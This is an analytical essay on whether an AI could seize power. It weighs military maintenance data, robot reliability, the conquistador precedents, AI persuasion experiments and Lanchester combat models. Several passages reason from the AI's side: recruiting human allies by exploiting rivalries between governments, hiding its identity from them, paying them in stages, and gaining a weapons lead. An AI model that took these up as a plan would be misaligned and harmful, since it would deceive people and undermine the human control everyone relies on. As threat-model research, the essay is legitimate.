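The Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) compared the F-35's results for fiscal 2024 with the minimum targets the services had set. The average F-35 was available half of the time, 17 percentage points below the average minimum. Air Force jets deployed abroad were mission capable 69 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for those at their home bases and 42 per cent for those used in training. That pattern would make sense if the Air Force sent scarce parts where it most needed them, but the Marine Corps's deployed jets did worse than those at home. Only the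 Navy's non-deployed jets met any of the targets.

Other American aircraft do better. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that 67 per cent of the Air Force's whole fleet was mission capable in fiscal 2024. In *Availability, Use, and Operating and Support Costs of F-35 Fighter Aircraft* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, found that F-35s become less available as they age and are available less often, sometimes much less, than other fighters of the same age. In a newer forecast, *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, CBO expects the availability of American fighters as a whole to decline between 2026 and 2040 because F-35s will make up more of the fleet, even though the fleet will be younger on average than in 2025.

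Commanders plan around such rates by keeping more machines than they intend to use. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's report for fiscal 2025, advises planning for 12 test aircraft to have eight ready for most missions. An AI that captured an air force would need the same surplus. It would also face the expense of keeping the aircraft running. The inspector general puts the cost of operating and supporting the F-35s at $1.58 trillion, on top of $442 billion to acquire them.

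### Why the aircraft are not ready

A shortage of spare parts is the main problem. The office that runs the F-35 programme told GAO that it had long underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2024 report from the test office DOT&E, concludes that the quickest way to get more jets flying is to increase the supply of spares, either by buying more or by having depots repair broken parts faster. It also reports that over several years the jets generally needed fewer part removals and less unplanned maintenance, with little apparent effect on how many were ready to fly.

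Squadrons that cannot get a part take it from another aircraft, a practice known as cannibalization. One Navy squadron in California took 89 parts from its F-35s between November 2024 and February 2025. This gets one jet flying but leaves another without the part. It also uses up technicians' time and can break the part while it is being moved.

Shortages of a few parts can keep a fleet on the ground for much of the time. A 2025 study by the F-35's main contractor found that suppliers could meet demand for 95 per cent of the jet's parts but would fall short on 2 per cent, or 48 parts. GAO had earlier identified some of these, such as the canopy over the cockpit, as leading reasons why jets could not fly.

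GAO also blames slow depots, corrosion, inadequate training and missing technical data, meaning the drawings and instructions needed for repairs. The manufacturers hold much of this data, so military technicians cannot fix some of the corrosion without a contractor's help. Several of these faults stem from an early decision to spend money on new aircraft before the depots to repair them. Production and repair still compete, because the same suppliers make engine parts for new and old jets. An AI trying to multiply its robots quickly would face the same choice, because each motor it put into a new robot would be unavailable for repairs.

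Better management could fix some of this. Maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although they had the data to predict the need. They also carried out inspections separately when they could have combined them. The Pentagon had no record of how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were. An AI with access to the data could probably correct these problems within weeks, and with the manufacturers' files it would also have the technical data it needed. But it could not make canopies or remove corrosion by planning. The programme office's recovery plan, which combines better management with physical work of this kind, is slow and expensive. It calls for $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031 and aims for a mission capable rate of 80 per cent by 2030. The office expects readiness to get worse before it improves.

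### From stealth fighters to drones

These audits describe one of the most complicated machines in any armed force, in peacetime, and may be a poor guide to a war fought with simple drones. A small quadcopter has no stealth coating, canopy or ejection seat, and its operator can replace a broken propeller in minutes. Readiness standards also matter less in an emergency. Marine Corps training jets were fully mission capable only 0.5 per cent of the time in fiscal 2024, but they could perform at least one mission 44 per cent of the time, and a commander under attack would use any jet that could do so. On the other hand, the jets achieved these rates while depots were safe from attack and contractors came to work, and a war could lower them.

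Drones have no pilot on board, but they still need people on the ground. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. A continuous drone patrol with a pilot and a sensor operator therefore needs at least eight people at the controls, not counting cover for leave and training. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took about 170 people to keep one Predator, a large armed surveillance drone, in the air for 24 hours. That figure is old, and it includes many people who steered the aircraft or studied its video, which software can increasingly do. Others fuelled, armed, inspected and repaired it. An AI could do without the first group much sooner than the second, so its drones would need far fewer people, but still some.

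### How often robots break

The best-known measurements of robot reliability outside factories are about twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of uncrewed ground vehicle in military or search-and-rescue use. One study followed the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center, another covered 13 robots in regular use over two years, and the other eight were field tests. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis from the same research, found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure.

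If each repair takes five hours, as in the earlier illustration, a machine with an MTBF of 20 hours is available 80 per cent of the time, and one with an MTBF of 6 hours is available 55 per cent of the time. The most frequent physical faults were in the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things. Robots also lost their wireless links in built-up areas and encountered terrain on which their designers had not tested them. In two of the studies Carlson examined, two thirds of the failures could be repaired in the field. In another, 94 per cent of the failures stopped the robot from working until someone fixed it.

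Control software and batteries have improved greatly since then, and a robot that steers itself depends less on a radio link. Today's military robots are surely more reliable, but few public, independent measurements show by how much.

Factory robots seem to fail far less often than the robots in Carlson's studies. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, lists manufacturers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about four and a half to eleven years of continuous work. A fleet of 100,000 working robots would have one failure an hour if the MTBF were 100,000 hours, and 5,000 an hour if it were 20 hours. The manufacturers' claims are sellers' figures, and Sickler, who himself worked for a company in the business, warns that complete workcells, in which a robot works with other equipment, may be less reliable than users expect. A large gap is still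 plausible, because a factory arm is bolted to a clean floor, repeats the same movements and draws power from a cable, while Carlson's robots drove through rubble.

How much the gap matters in a takeover depends on the task. An AI that ran mines and factories could arrange the workplace to suit its machines and might come close to the makers' figures. It could not choose the conditions for machines patrolling a hostile city, where the inhabitants would have good reason to make those conditions worse.

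Humanoid robots fall somewhere between the two, and independent failure data for them are even harder to find. If a machine has n parts, each of which fails every M hours on average and stops the machine when it does, the machine fails about every M/n hours. A humanoid with 40 joint motors that each fail every 40,000 hours on average, the lowest figure manufacturers claim for whole factory robots, would have a motor failure about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. If each motor lasted 4,000 hours, the robot would fail about every four days. The numbers for the humanoid are invented, but they show why Lee dwells on a worn-out elbow in his debate with Cotra.

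### Throwing machines away

An AI could avoid repairs altogether by building cheap machines and discarding them when they break. Attack drones are already treated this way. Some explode on their targets, and in a war many others are lost before they can wear out. Availability in the ordinary sense therefore matters little compared with the chance that a drone works when first unpacked. If 70 per cent work, an attacker needs about 143 drones to get 100 that fly.

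Replacing robots instead of repairing them shifts the burden from repair shops to factories. If an AI replaced each of the 100,000 illustrative robots after its first failure, it would need 1,000 new robots an hour, or 8.8 million a year, to keep that many working. Cotra says manufacturers now make humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands. Delivery would be less of an obstacle. If each robot weighed 50 kg, replacements would total 1,200 tonnes a day, a small fraction of the 32,000 tonnes that the German army needed in 1941. Repairs that used 2 kg of parts each would need only about 46 tonnes a day.

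Doubling how long the machines last halves the number of replacements, and at 10,000 hours the AI would need only 88,000 a year. But the cheapest machines are unlikely to last that long. Replacement therefore suits a short campaign with simple weapons much better than years of policing or running power stations. The machines that make the drones also break, and the AI can't just discard them, because they are large, expensive and slow to replace.

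### Robots that repair robots

The other way to dispense with human technicians is to have the robots do the work. Robots that are mending others cannot do anything else, so if one robot carries out each repair, the share of the fleet left for other tasks is

2 × availability − 1.

With an MTBF of 100 hours and a five-hour repair, about 90 per cent of the robots are free for other work. With an MTBF of 20 hours, 60 per cent are free. At 6 hours, the low end of Carlson's range, only 9 per cent are free, because 45 per cent are broken and another 45 per cent are repairing them. If repairs take as long as the average time between failures, no robots are free. Clumsy robots would reach that point at a higher MTBF, since a repair that takes a person five hours might take them fifty. Dexterity and reliability therefore have to improve together before a robot workforce can maintain itself, but once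 they have, maintenance occupies only a modest share of the robots.

Robots that repair other robots would still need parts. The F-35 squadrons had trained technicians but still stripped their own aircraft for parts. A robot fleet cut off from its factories could do the same, but it would shrink. Suppose one failure in ten requires a part that nobody can make any more. For every five robots with such a fault, the AI strips one to repair the other four. With a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours, half of the fleet would be gone in about five months. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, it would take about four years, and an AI that could get a parts factory running in that time would no longer need to strip its robots.

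## Case histories: small forces that conquered large societies

An attacker with few machines and soldiers can sometimes use other people's. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed three such cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each led between 170 and about 1,000 Europeans against much larger and richer societies, and each got most of what he wanted within a few years. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can conquer large parts of the world even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place, has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, and quarrels internally.

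He was answering the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, perhaps by inventing nanotechnology. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Growing an army from 500 to 100,000 this way takes fewer than eight doublings.

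Kokotajlo is not a historian and based the essay on Wikipedia articles, though he says the histories he read afterwards confirmed it. Many of the troop numbers come from chroniclers who had reasons to exaggerate, so they are rough at best.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire ruled several million people, many of whom resented paying it tribute. The Tlaxcalans, whom the Aztecs had never conquered, fought Cortés first and then joined him. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. In the summer of 1520 a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The survivors took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, who could have killed them but decided to help.

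By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of the army or less, and local people did most of the fighting and much of the hauling. Tlaxcalan porters carried 13 small warships in pieces over the mountains to the lake that surrounded the city.

The essay describes Cortés as cut off from resupply, but the number of Spaniards had doubled since the landing despite the losses. Many of the new men came from a force twice the size of his own that his superiors had sent to arrest him. He defeated it and enlisted the survivors.

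Smallpox arrived in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor along with a large part of the population. Several readers of the essay objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquest, since Old World infections eventually killed perhaps 90 per cent of the people of the Americas, and a society with such losses can no longer organize a defence. Kokotajlo conceded for a while that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but later withdrew this. For *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down forecasts before reading a nineteenth-century history and scored them afterwards. There he points out that Cortés controlled the empire before smallpox arrived and that the disease ravaged Tlaxcala too. He concludes that Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. That is one reader's guess, but the timing supports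 part of it. Most of the population loss came in the decades after 1521, so it helps explain Spain's later hold on Mexico more than Cortés's initial victory.

### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had already killed many people and helped start a civil war between two heirs to the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca and came with a largely unarmed retinue. Pizarro's men killed the retinue and seized him. Atahualpa's army stood nearby but did not attack, apparently fearing for his safety. Pizarro gave orders in Atahualpa's name for months before executing him.

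Pizarro then allied himself with Atahualpa's Inca enemies, who helped him into the capital, Cuzco. Peoples the Incas had conquered also joined him. The Huanca of the central highlands later brought knotted-cord accounts to a Spanish court to show how much food and how many porters they had provided. The Inca state had built much of the supply system that the Spaniards used, and they ate from the storehouses it had placed along its roads for its own armies.

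Pizarro had the advantage of having talked to Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. But they learned quickly. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He could not retake Cuzco, and his followers drifted away. Spain did not gain full control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

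### Ports and armies in Asia

Albuquerque's campaign is Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection that disease explains such conquests, because it involved neither plague nor civil war, and Albuquerque's opponents sometimes had more cannon than he did. The Portuguese planned to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. A Hindu privateer named Timoji helped him at Goa, and Chinese merchants lent him boats at Malacca.

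Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. But Albuquerque's assault on Aden failed that year, leaving open the Red Sea route that the Portuguese most wanted to close. His conquests were also limited to harbours that his ships could supply and defend from the sea, and he left the large inland states alone.

India supplied most of the soldiers and much of the money for its own conquest by the British East India Company, a trading firm. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had roughly 3,000 men, about two thirds of them Indian soldiers called sepoys, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Most of the ruler's army never fought, because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in a plot that Bengal's leading bankers supported. The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive another £234,000. In 1765, after a further war, the Mughal emperor granted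 the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more sepoys, who conquered more territory. By 1857 its armies had about 45,000 British soldiers and well over 200,000 Indian ones.

### Were the weapons or the allies more important?

Many historians used to explain European expansion by a "military revolution". According to this thesis, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger, better-trained armies and build bureaucracies to run them (summarized in Kinkel's 2019 review of J.C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*). Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* offers a related argument, that a peculiar form of military competition drove European innovation (as described in a review on Book Marks).

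Sharman objects that Europeans did not send those armies overseas. Adventurers and chartered companies led the expansion in small groups. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their success before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards strong states. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, the Europeans accepted the authority of Asian empires because they knew those empires could field far larger forces. The publisher's summary at the London Review Bookshop adds two other factors, disease in the Americas and control of the seas, which Asian and African powers hardly contested because they were focused on land.

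Matthew Restall makes a similar case about the Americas in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He rejects the story that a few exceptional white men carried out the conquest, because the Spaniards fought alongside Africans and were vastly outnumbered by their own native allies. He also calls it a myth that the conquest was complete within a few years. A commenter who recommended both books to Kokotajlo said that the right answer to how Europeans conquered these places is "They didn't." The commenter argued that Cortés and Pizarro had toppled two young and unpopular empires, and that most people in the Americas lived outside effective Spanish control for generations. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the losers' last realistic chance to expel the invaders passed, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. Kokotajlo's test seems better for judging a takeover.

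There is also a good case that weapons mattered. Tlaxcala had tens of thousands of warriors before 1519 but had not overthrown the Aztecs. It joined Cortés after fighting him and seeing what his soldiers could do, and he would have had little to offer if he had lost his battles. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most useful technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought that the ships on the lake may have been indispensable. Restall himself gives the steel sword much of the credit. The two explanations are compatible, since better weapons made a few hundred Spaniards worth joining and so brought them the allies they needed to win. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often better technology prevails, which requires statistics on many wars.

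### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. When a listener at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he recalled perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered, found little and starved.

Some small expeditions failed badly. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of 110 men and fatally wounded its leader. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with about 600 men. He and about half of them died, and the expedition founded no colony. Herders at the Cape of Good Hope killed Albuquerque's predecessor and more than 50 of his men in 1510. Chinese warships drove the Portuguese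 off their coast in 1521 and 1522.

These expeditions carried much the same weapons as the successful ones. But Florida had no large empire whose storehouses and discontented subjects an invader could use. The Maya had no single ruler to kidnap, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. Today's world, with about 200 states, is more like the Maya than the Incas in this respect, although its chip factories and cloud computing are far more concentrated than its governments.

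Counting the failed expeditions also lowers the estimated odds of success. If twelve failed for every three that succeeded, each had a 20 per cent chance. Spain could keep trying because the crown lost little when an expedition failed, and the next victims seldom heard about it. A single AI with only one attempt would be in a worse position than the conquistadors were as a group. Many AIs, or many copies of one AI, could try repeatedly, but people today would hear of the first serious attempt within hours and would probably guard against a second.

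### Could an AI find allies like these?

The case histories support the logistics argument in that conquest and rule took enormous manpower, with perhaps 100,000 people to capture one city and more than 200,000 soldiers to hold India. They weaken it in that the conquerors did not have to bring these people, train most of them or carry their food. Cortés assembled his army in two years, much faster than Spain could have recruited and shipped one. An AI might likewise acquire force quickly by using what already exists, rather than slowly by building it.

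Kokotajlo imagines a war between ordinary humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" that the second side wins, leaving the advisers as the real rulers. This would first require divisions to exploit, and those plainly exist. Governments fear one another, and an AI could offer one of them intelligence, weapon designs or help in breaking into a rival's networks. Accepting might be sensible for each government even if it is disastrous for all of them. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay on how weaker societies responded to colonizers, points out that even with centuries of hindsight it is hard to say what Moctezuma should have done. Tlaxcala gained from siding with Spain, which treated it better than its neighbours, but it too ended up under Spanish rule.

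The AIs might also be divided. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes that the analogy assumes several misaligned AIs, some of which expect to lose ground to the others. That could push one to act early, while it was still weak enough to need human help. The conquistadors fought among themselves and still won, so rivalry between AIs would not necessarily prevent a conquest. But it would let people choose which AI to side with, and it would give a rival AI a motive to expose another's plot.

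### What the persuasion experiments measured

An AI would have to talk people into becoming its allies, and recent systems are very good at one form of persuasion, changing people's opinions of policies in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a human or an AI, without being told which. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved them about 5 points further than the debaters did. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by about 4 points.

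The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, most of the effects had gone. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. It had no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

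An army of allies has to accept danger, act together and keep obeying after a defeat. Giving up part of a £1 bonus after a ten-minute chat with a stranger is weak evidence of whether someone would do that. Cortés's allies had lasting reasons of their own to fight, which did not come from a conversation. If their enthusiasm had fallen to a seventh of its original level after ten months, he would not have survived to besiege Tenochtitlan. The decay may matter less than it seems, because an AI could talk to millions of people every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

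The conquerors also dealt with rulers and generals whom others already obeyed, so they did not have to persuade soldiers one by one. Clive kept tens of thousands of men out of the battle by winning over Mir Jafar and a few of his associates. An AI would gain more by persuading one such person than by persuading a million small donors, but that person would probably be harder to persuade. A general has months to think about treason, advisers to consult and, increasingly, an AI of his own to check the claims, so the volume of messages should help much less.

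### Promises and betrayal

A potential ally also has to believe that the AI will keep its side of the bargain. The Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with their native allies, who could not have known beforehand that they would. Today anyone an AI approaches can read about how the Spaniards broke their promises to Tlaxcala. An AI could avoid this problem by hiding its identity or working through a human leader, so that its allies would not know whom they were serving. It could also pay them in stages, so that they would not have to trust it for long.

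Promises about the distant future are harder to make believable. An AI has an obvious reason to share control with people while they run its power stations and repair its machines, but much less reason once robots can do that work. Its dependence on human allies makes its promise to them believable, but also means they can destroy it. The British faced this danger in 1857, when most of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied. They held on because many other Indian troops stayed loyal or joined them and because reinforcements came from Britain. Afterwards they kept at least one British soldier for every two or three Indian soldiers. An AI in the same position would need robots in place of those British soldiers, or other human allies willing to fight the mutineers. Mutineers who worked at its data centre might not have to fight, because they could cut the power.

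## War datasets and combat models: when better technology beats larger numbers

A small force can make up for its size with better weapons, and a simple model of combat gives an estimate of how much better they have to be. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose B Blue soldiers and R Red soldiers shoot at each other. Each Blue soldier puts b enemies out of action per hour, and each Red soldier r. These rates are what "quality" means here, and they depend on weapons, training and how hard the other side is to hit. Then

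Blue's losses per hour = r × R, and Red's losses per hour = b × B.

As Blue shrinks, B² falls at the rate of 2B times Blue's losses, so bB² falls by 2brBR per hour. By the same steps, rR² also falls by 2brBR per hour. The gap between bB² and rR² therefore never changes, and the side that starts with the larger of the two still has soldiers when the other has none. Under this square law,

fighting strength = quality × number².

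Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through. In Lanchester's example, one machine-gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, yet it takes 250 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen. Each gunner draws the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy, that survivors shift their fire as targets fall, and that nobody retreats, surrenders, receives reinforcements or runs out of ammunition. When these conditions fail, a linear law may apply instead, in which fighting strength is quality × number. In a sword fight, for example, most men face one opponent at a time while the rest wait behind them. Lanchester got the same result for guns fired into an area instead of at visible targets, because a larger force in that area is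 hit by more of the bullets.

| Outnumbered by | Quality needed, square law | Quality needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 10 to 1 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

A small force with excellent weapons should keep its distance and stay hidden. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each 16 times as effective as a rifleman, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the gunners win. If the riflemen rush forward and lose half their number on the way, they still win, because the remaining 600 have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 16 × 100² = 160,000.

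Under the square law, an attacker also gains by fighting its enemies separately. A force outnumbered 10 to 1 needs a hundredfold advantage in quality against a united enemy. If the enemy arrives in ten equal parts, one after another, a tenfold advantage is enough, and if it arrives in a hundred parts, equal quality is enough. An AI facing about 200 states might gain a similar advantage, but only if they did not join forces after the first defeat.

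### Tests against real battles

Christopher Lawrence directs the Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on past wars. His *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests of these laws. None established the square law for ground combat, and none really established the linear law either. Other researchers carried out eight of the tests independently, but all nine used datasets built by the institute, so errors in its data could affect them all.

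Three of the tests used data on the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. Jerome Bracken's was the earliest. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) revised it, added air sorties to the data and found that neither the linear law nor the square law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well and that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well. When Lucas and John Dinges later counted only the troops who were fighting each day at Kursk, the linear law explained about 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law about 29 per cent.

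Lanchester wrote that the square law applied to military operations "broadly, if imperfectly", so Lawrence goes too far in adding that Lanchester did not expect it to hold on land. Lanchester did expect it to work better for ships and aircraft, which aim at individual targets in the open. But Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow the square law either. Air combat differs between attack and defence, which Lanchester's equations do not allow for.

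These results favour a small force with good weapons, because there is little evidence that it would need weapons a hundred times better to offset odds of 10 to 1. But the armies in the Ardennes and at Kursk had broadly similar equipment, so those battles show little about what happens when one side's weapons are a hundred times better.

### Omdurman and 73 Easting

Some battles come closer to that. At Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898, a British and Egyptian army of about 25,000 met some 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state. The Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight against artillery, machine guns and magazine rifles. Around 11,000 Mahdists and about 50 British and Egyptian soldiers died. Herbert Kitchener, who commanded the winning army, had brought in most of its firepower on a railway he had built across the desert for the campaign.

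The 1991 Gulf War produced an equally lopsided battle between two mechanized armies. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) describes how an American cavalry regiment ran into an Iraqi Republican Guard division in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley, while the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles.

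Under the square law, 21 vehicles need about eleven times the quality of their opponents to match 69. The American troop lost at most one vehicle to Iraqi fire, which implies a quality advantage of at least 116 times. Every published forecast of Coalition casualties in the war was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, disputes both common explanations of the 1991 Gulf War. Many strategists credited the Coalition's technology and concluded that precision strikes and control of information would decide future wars. Others thought the Iraqis had not fought. Biddle replies that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and that at least 600 of them belonged to units that resisted. At 73 Easting, Iraqi infantry let American vehicles drive past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and Iraqi armour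 counterattacked after dark. He also notes that two US Marine divisions with 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had modern ones. The Marines did not face the same opposition, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi mistakes exposed their forces to weapons that could exploit every opening, and without those mistakes Coalition losses might have reached the pre-war forecasts. He thinks the new weapons were also necessary, because earlier armies had been as unskilled as Iraq's without suffering such a defeat. Part of his evidence comes from a computer reconstruction of 73 Easting that analysts could rerun under changed conditions. Its results depend on what the programmers assumed about each weapon, and Biddle accepts that a simulation cannot replace observation.

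He extended the argument to land warfare since 1900 in his book *Military Power* (2004), which combines statistics, simulation and case studies of battles in 1918, 1944 and 1991. He argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than their number or equipment. Troops can survive against much better equipment if they disperse, use cover, combine different weapons and keep reserves in depth, but they suffer enormous losses if they don't. A weakness of this view is that skill is hard to measure except by results, and a historian can nearly always find mistakes made by a defeated army.

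If Biddle is right, people could blunt an AI's superior weapons by dispersing, hiding and training well. But most armies do not do this well, and an AI commander that rarely made mistakes might find many more of their mistakes than a human commander would. His theory is therefore weaker evidence against an AI takeover than it may seem.

### How advantages fade

A technological lead also shrinks when opponents obtain the same weapons. Two years before Omdurman, an Ethiopian army with tens of thousands of imported rifles destroyed a much smaller Italian force at Adwa. Opponents who cannot buy the weapons can change how they fight. After losing a series of open battles, North Vietnamese units learned to get so close to American troops that the Americans could not safely call in aircraft or artillery, as the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft recounts in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001).

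Terrain can have the same effect. Russian columns in the Caucasus could do little against Chechen fighters who attacked from beech forests and then vanished. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees and brought up heavy guns, but the war lasted from 1830 to 1859. An attacker who can change the terrain may still win, but only after a long delay.

### How often the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft also counted wars, using those between 1800 and 1998 in the Correlates of War, a standard dataset. He measured each side's power by multiplying its armed forces by its population, and included a war if the stronger side's product was at least ten times the weaker side's. A country with only 3.2 times as many soldiers and 3.2 times as many people as its opponent meets that threshold, since 3.2² is about 10.

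The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the roughly 170 wars, and its share rose over time. Arreguín-Toft explains this by the two sides' strategies. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger through "barbarism", meaning systematic attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides chose the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they chose different kinds. Wars with mismatched strategies also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7.

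The sample has several weaknesses. Only about 22 wars had mismatched strategies, so the 63 per cent represents about 14 victories. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and many colonial and civil wars left no record of forces or strategies. Strategies may also reflect how a war is going, because an army often turns to guerrilla fighting after losing its battles.

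The changing mix of strategies explains only a small part of the trend. Mismatched wars rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–1998. If the weaker side's odds had stayed the same in both matched and mismatched wars, that change would have raised its share of victories only from about 26 to 33 per cent.

Arreguín-Toft's measure of power also leaves out the quality of weapons. In his later book of the same title (2005), he argues that the pattern holds regardless of weapons technology. This claim is weaker than a finding that technology doesn't matter, and it covers only the technology gaps that have existed between human armies.

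In Arreguín-Toft's account, the stronger side loses when a long war wears down its public or ruling elite and it abandons a fight it could have continued. An AI would have no voters and might regard its survival as at stake. He also argues that guerrilla resistance depends on some moral restraint in the attacker, since fighters need a population to feed and hide them. He expects a strong attacker without that restraint to win. The 30 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that material superiority alone does not guarantee victory, but it gives little reason to think humanity could outlast a ruthless AI.

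### A lead of several decades

Many pessimists extrapolate from battles such as Omdurman. They reason that if a lead of about a generation can produce losses of a hundred to one, the number of soldiers facing an AI with weapons fifty years ahead might not matter. A squadron of modern fighters would be in little danger from any number of biplanes while its fuel and missiles lasted. An AI that did decades of research in a year or two could gain such a lead before its opponents responded.

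In Lanchester's equations, Red loses regardless of its numbers if r is zero, but those numbers still determine how long the war takes and how much ammunition Blue uses. If 1,000 invulnerable machines each destroy ten targets a day, destroying ten million targets takes almost three years and at least ten million hits.

A new weapon has no effect until it is built in quantity. If the weapons are vulnerable but have a hundredfold advantage in quality, 1,000 of them match 10,000 ordinary ones under the square law and 100,000 under the linear law. Both numbers are small compared with what the world's armed forces own. The new weapons also need ammunition, repairs and spare parts to keep working in the field, and making the parts may require factories as advanced as the weapons.

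The extrapolation also assumes that the lead stays secret, or at least that nobody can catch up or strike first. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but two years after the war it had only about a dozen, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the design. The United States also chose not to use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and we can't count on an AI to show the same restraint.

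Software is the main exception to the problem of quantity. An AI that found a much better way to aim or coordinate drones could update thousands of existing drones in minutes, provided it already controlled them. Its lead would then depend on access to other people's machines and be limited by what those machines could physically do.

### Precedents for an AI takeover

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency serves as a first estimate. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, applies six reference classes to superhuman AI: newly intelligent species, known extinction risks, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products. Depending on how he combines them, he estimates that AI will control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16 to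 26 per cent. His estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

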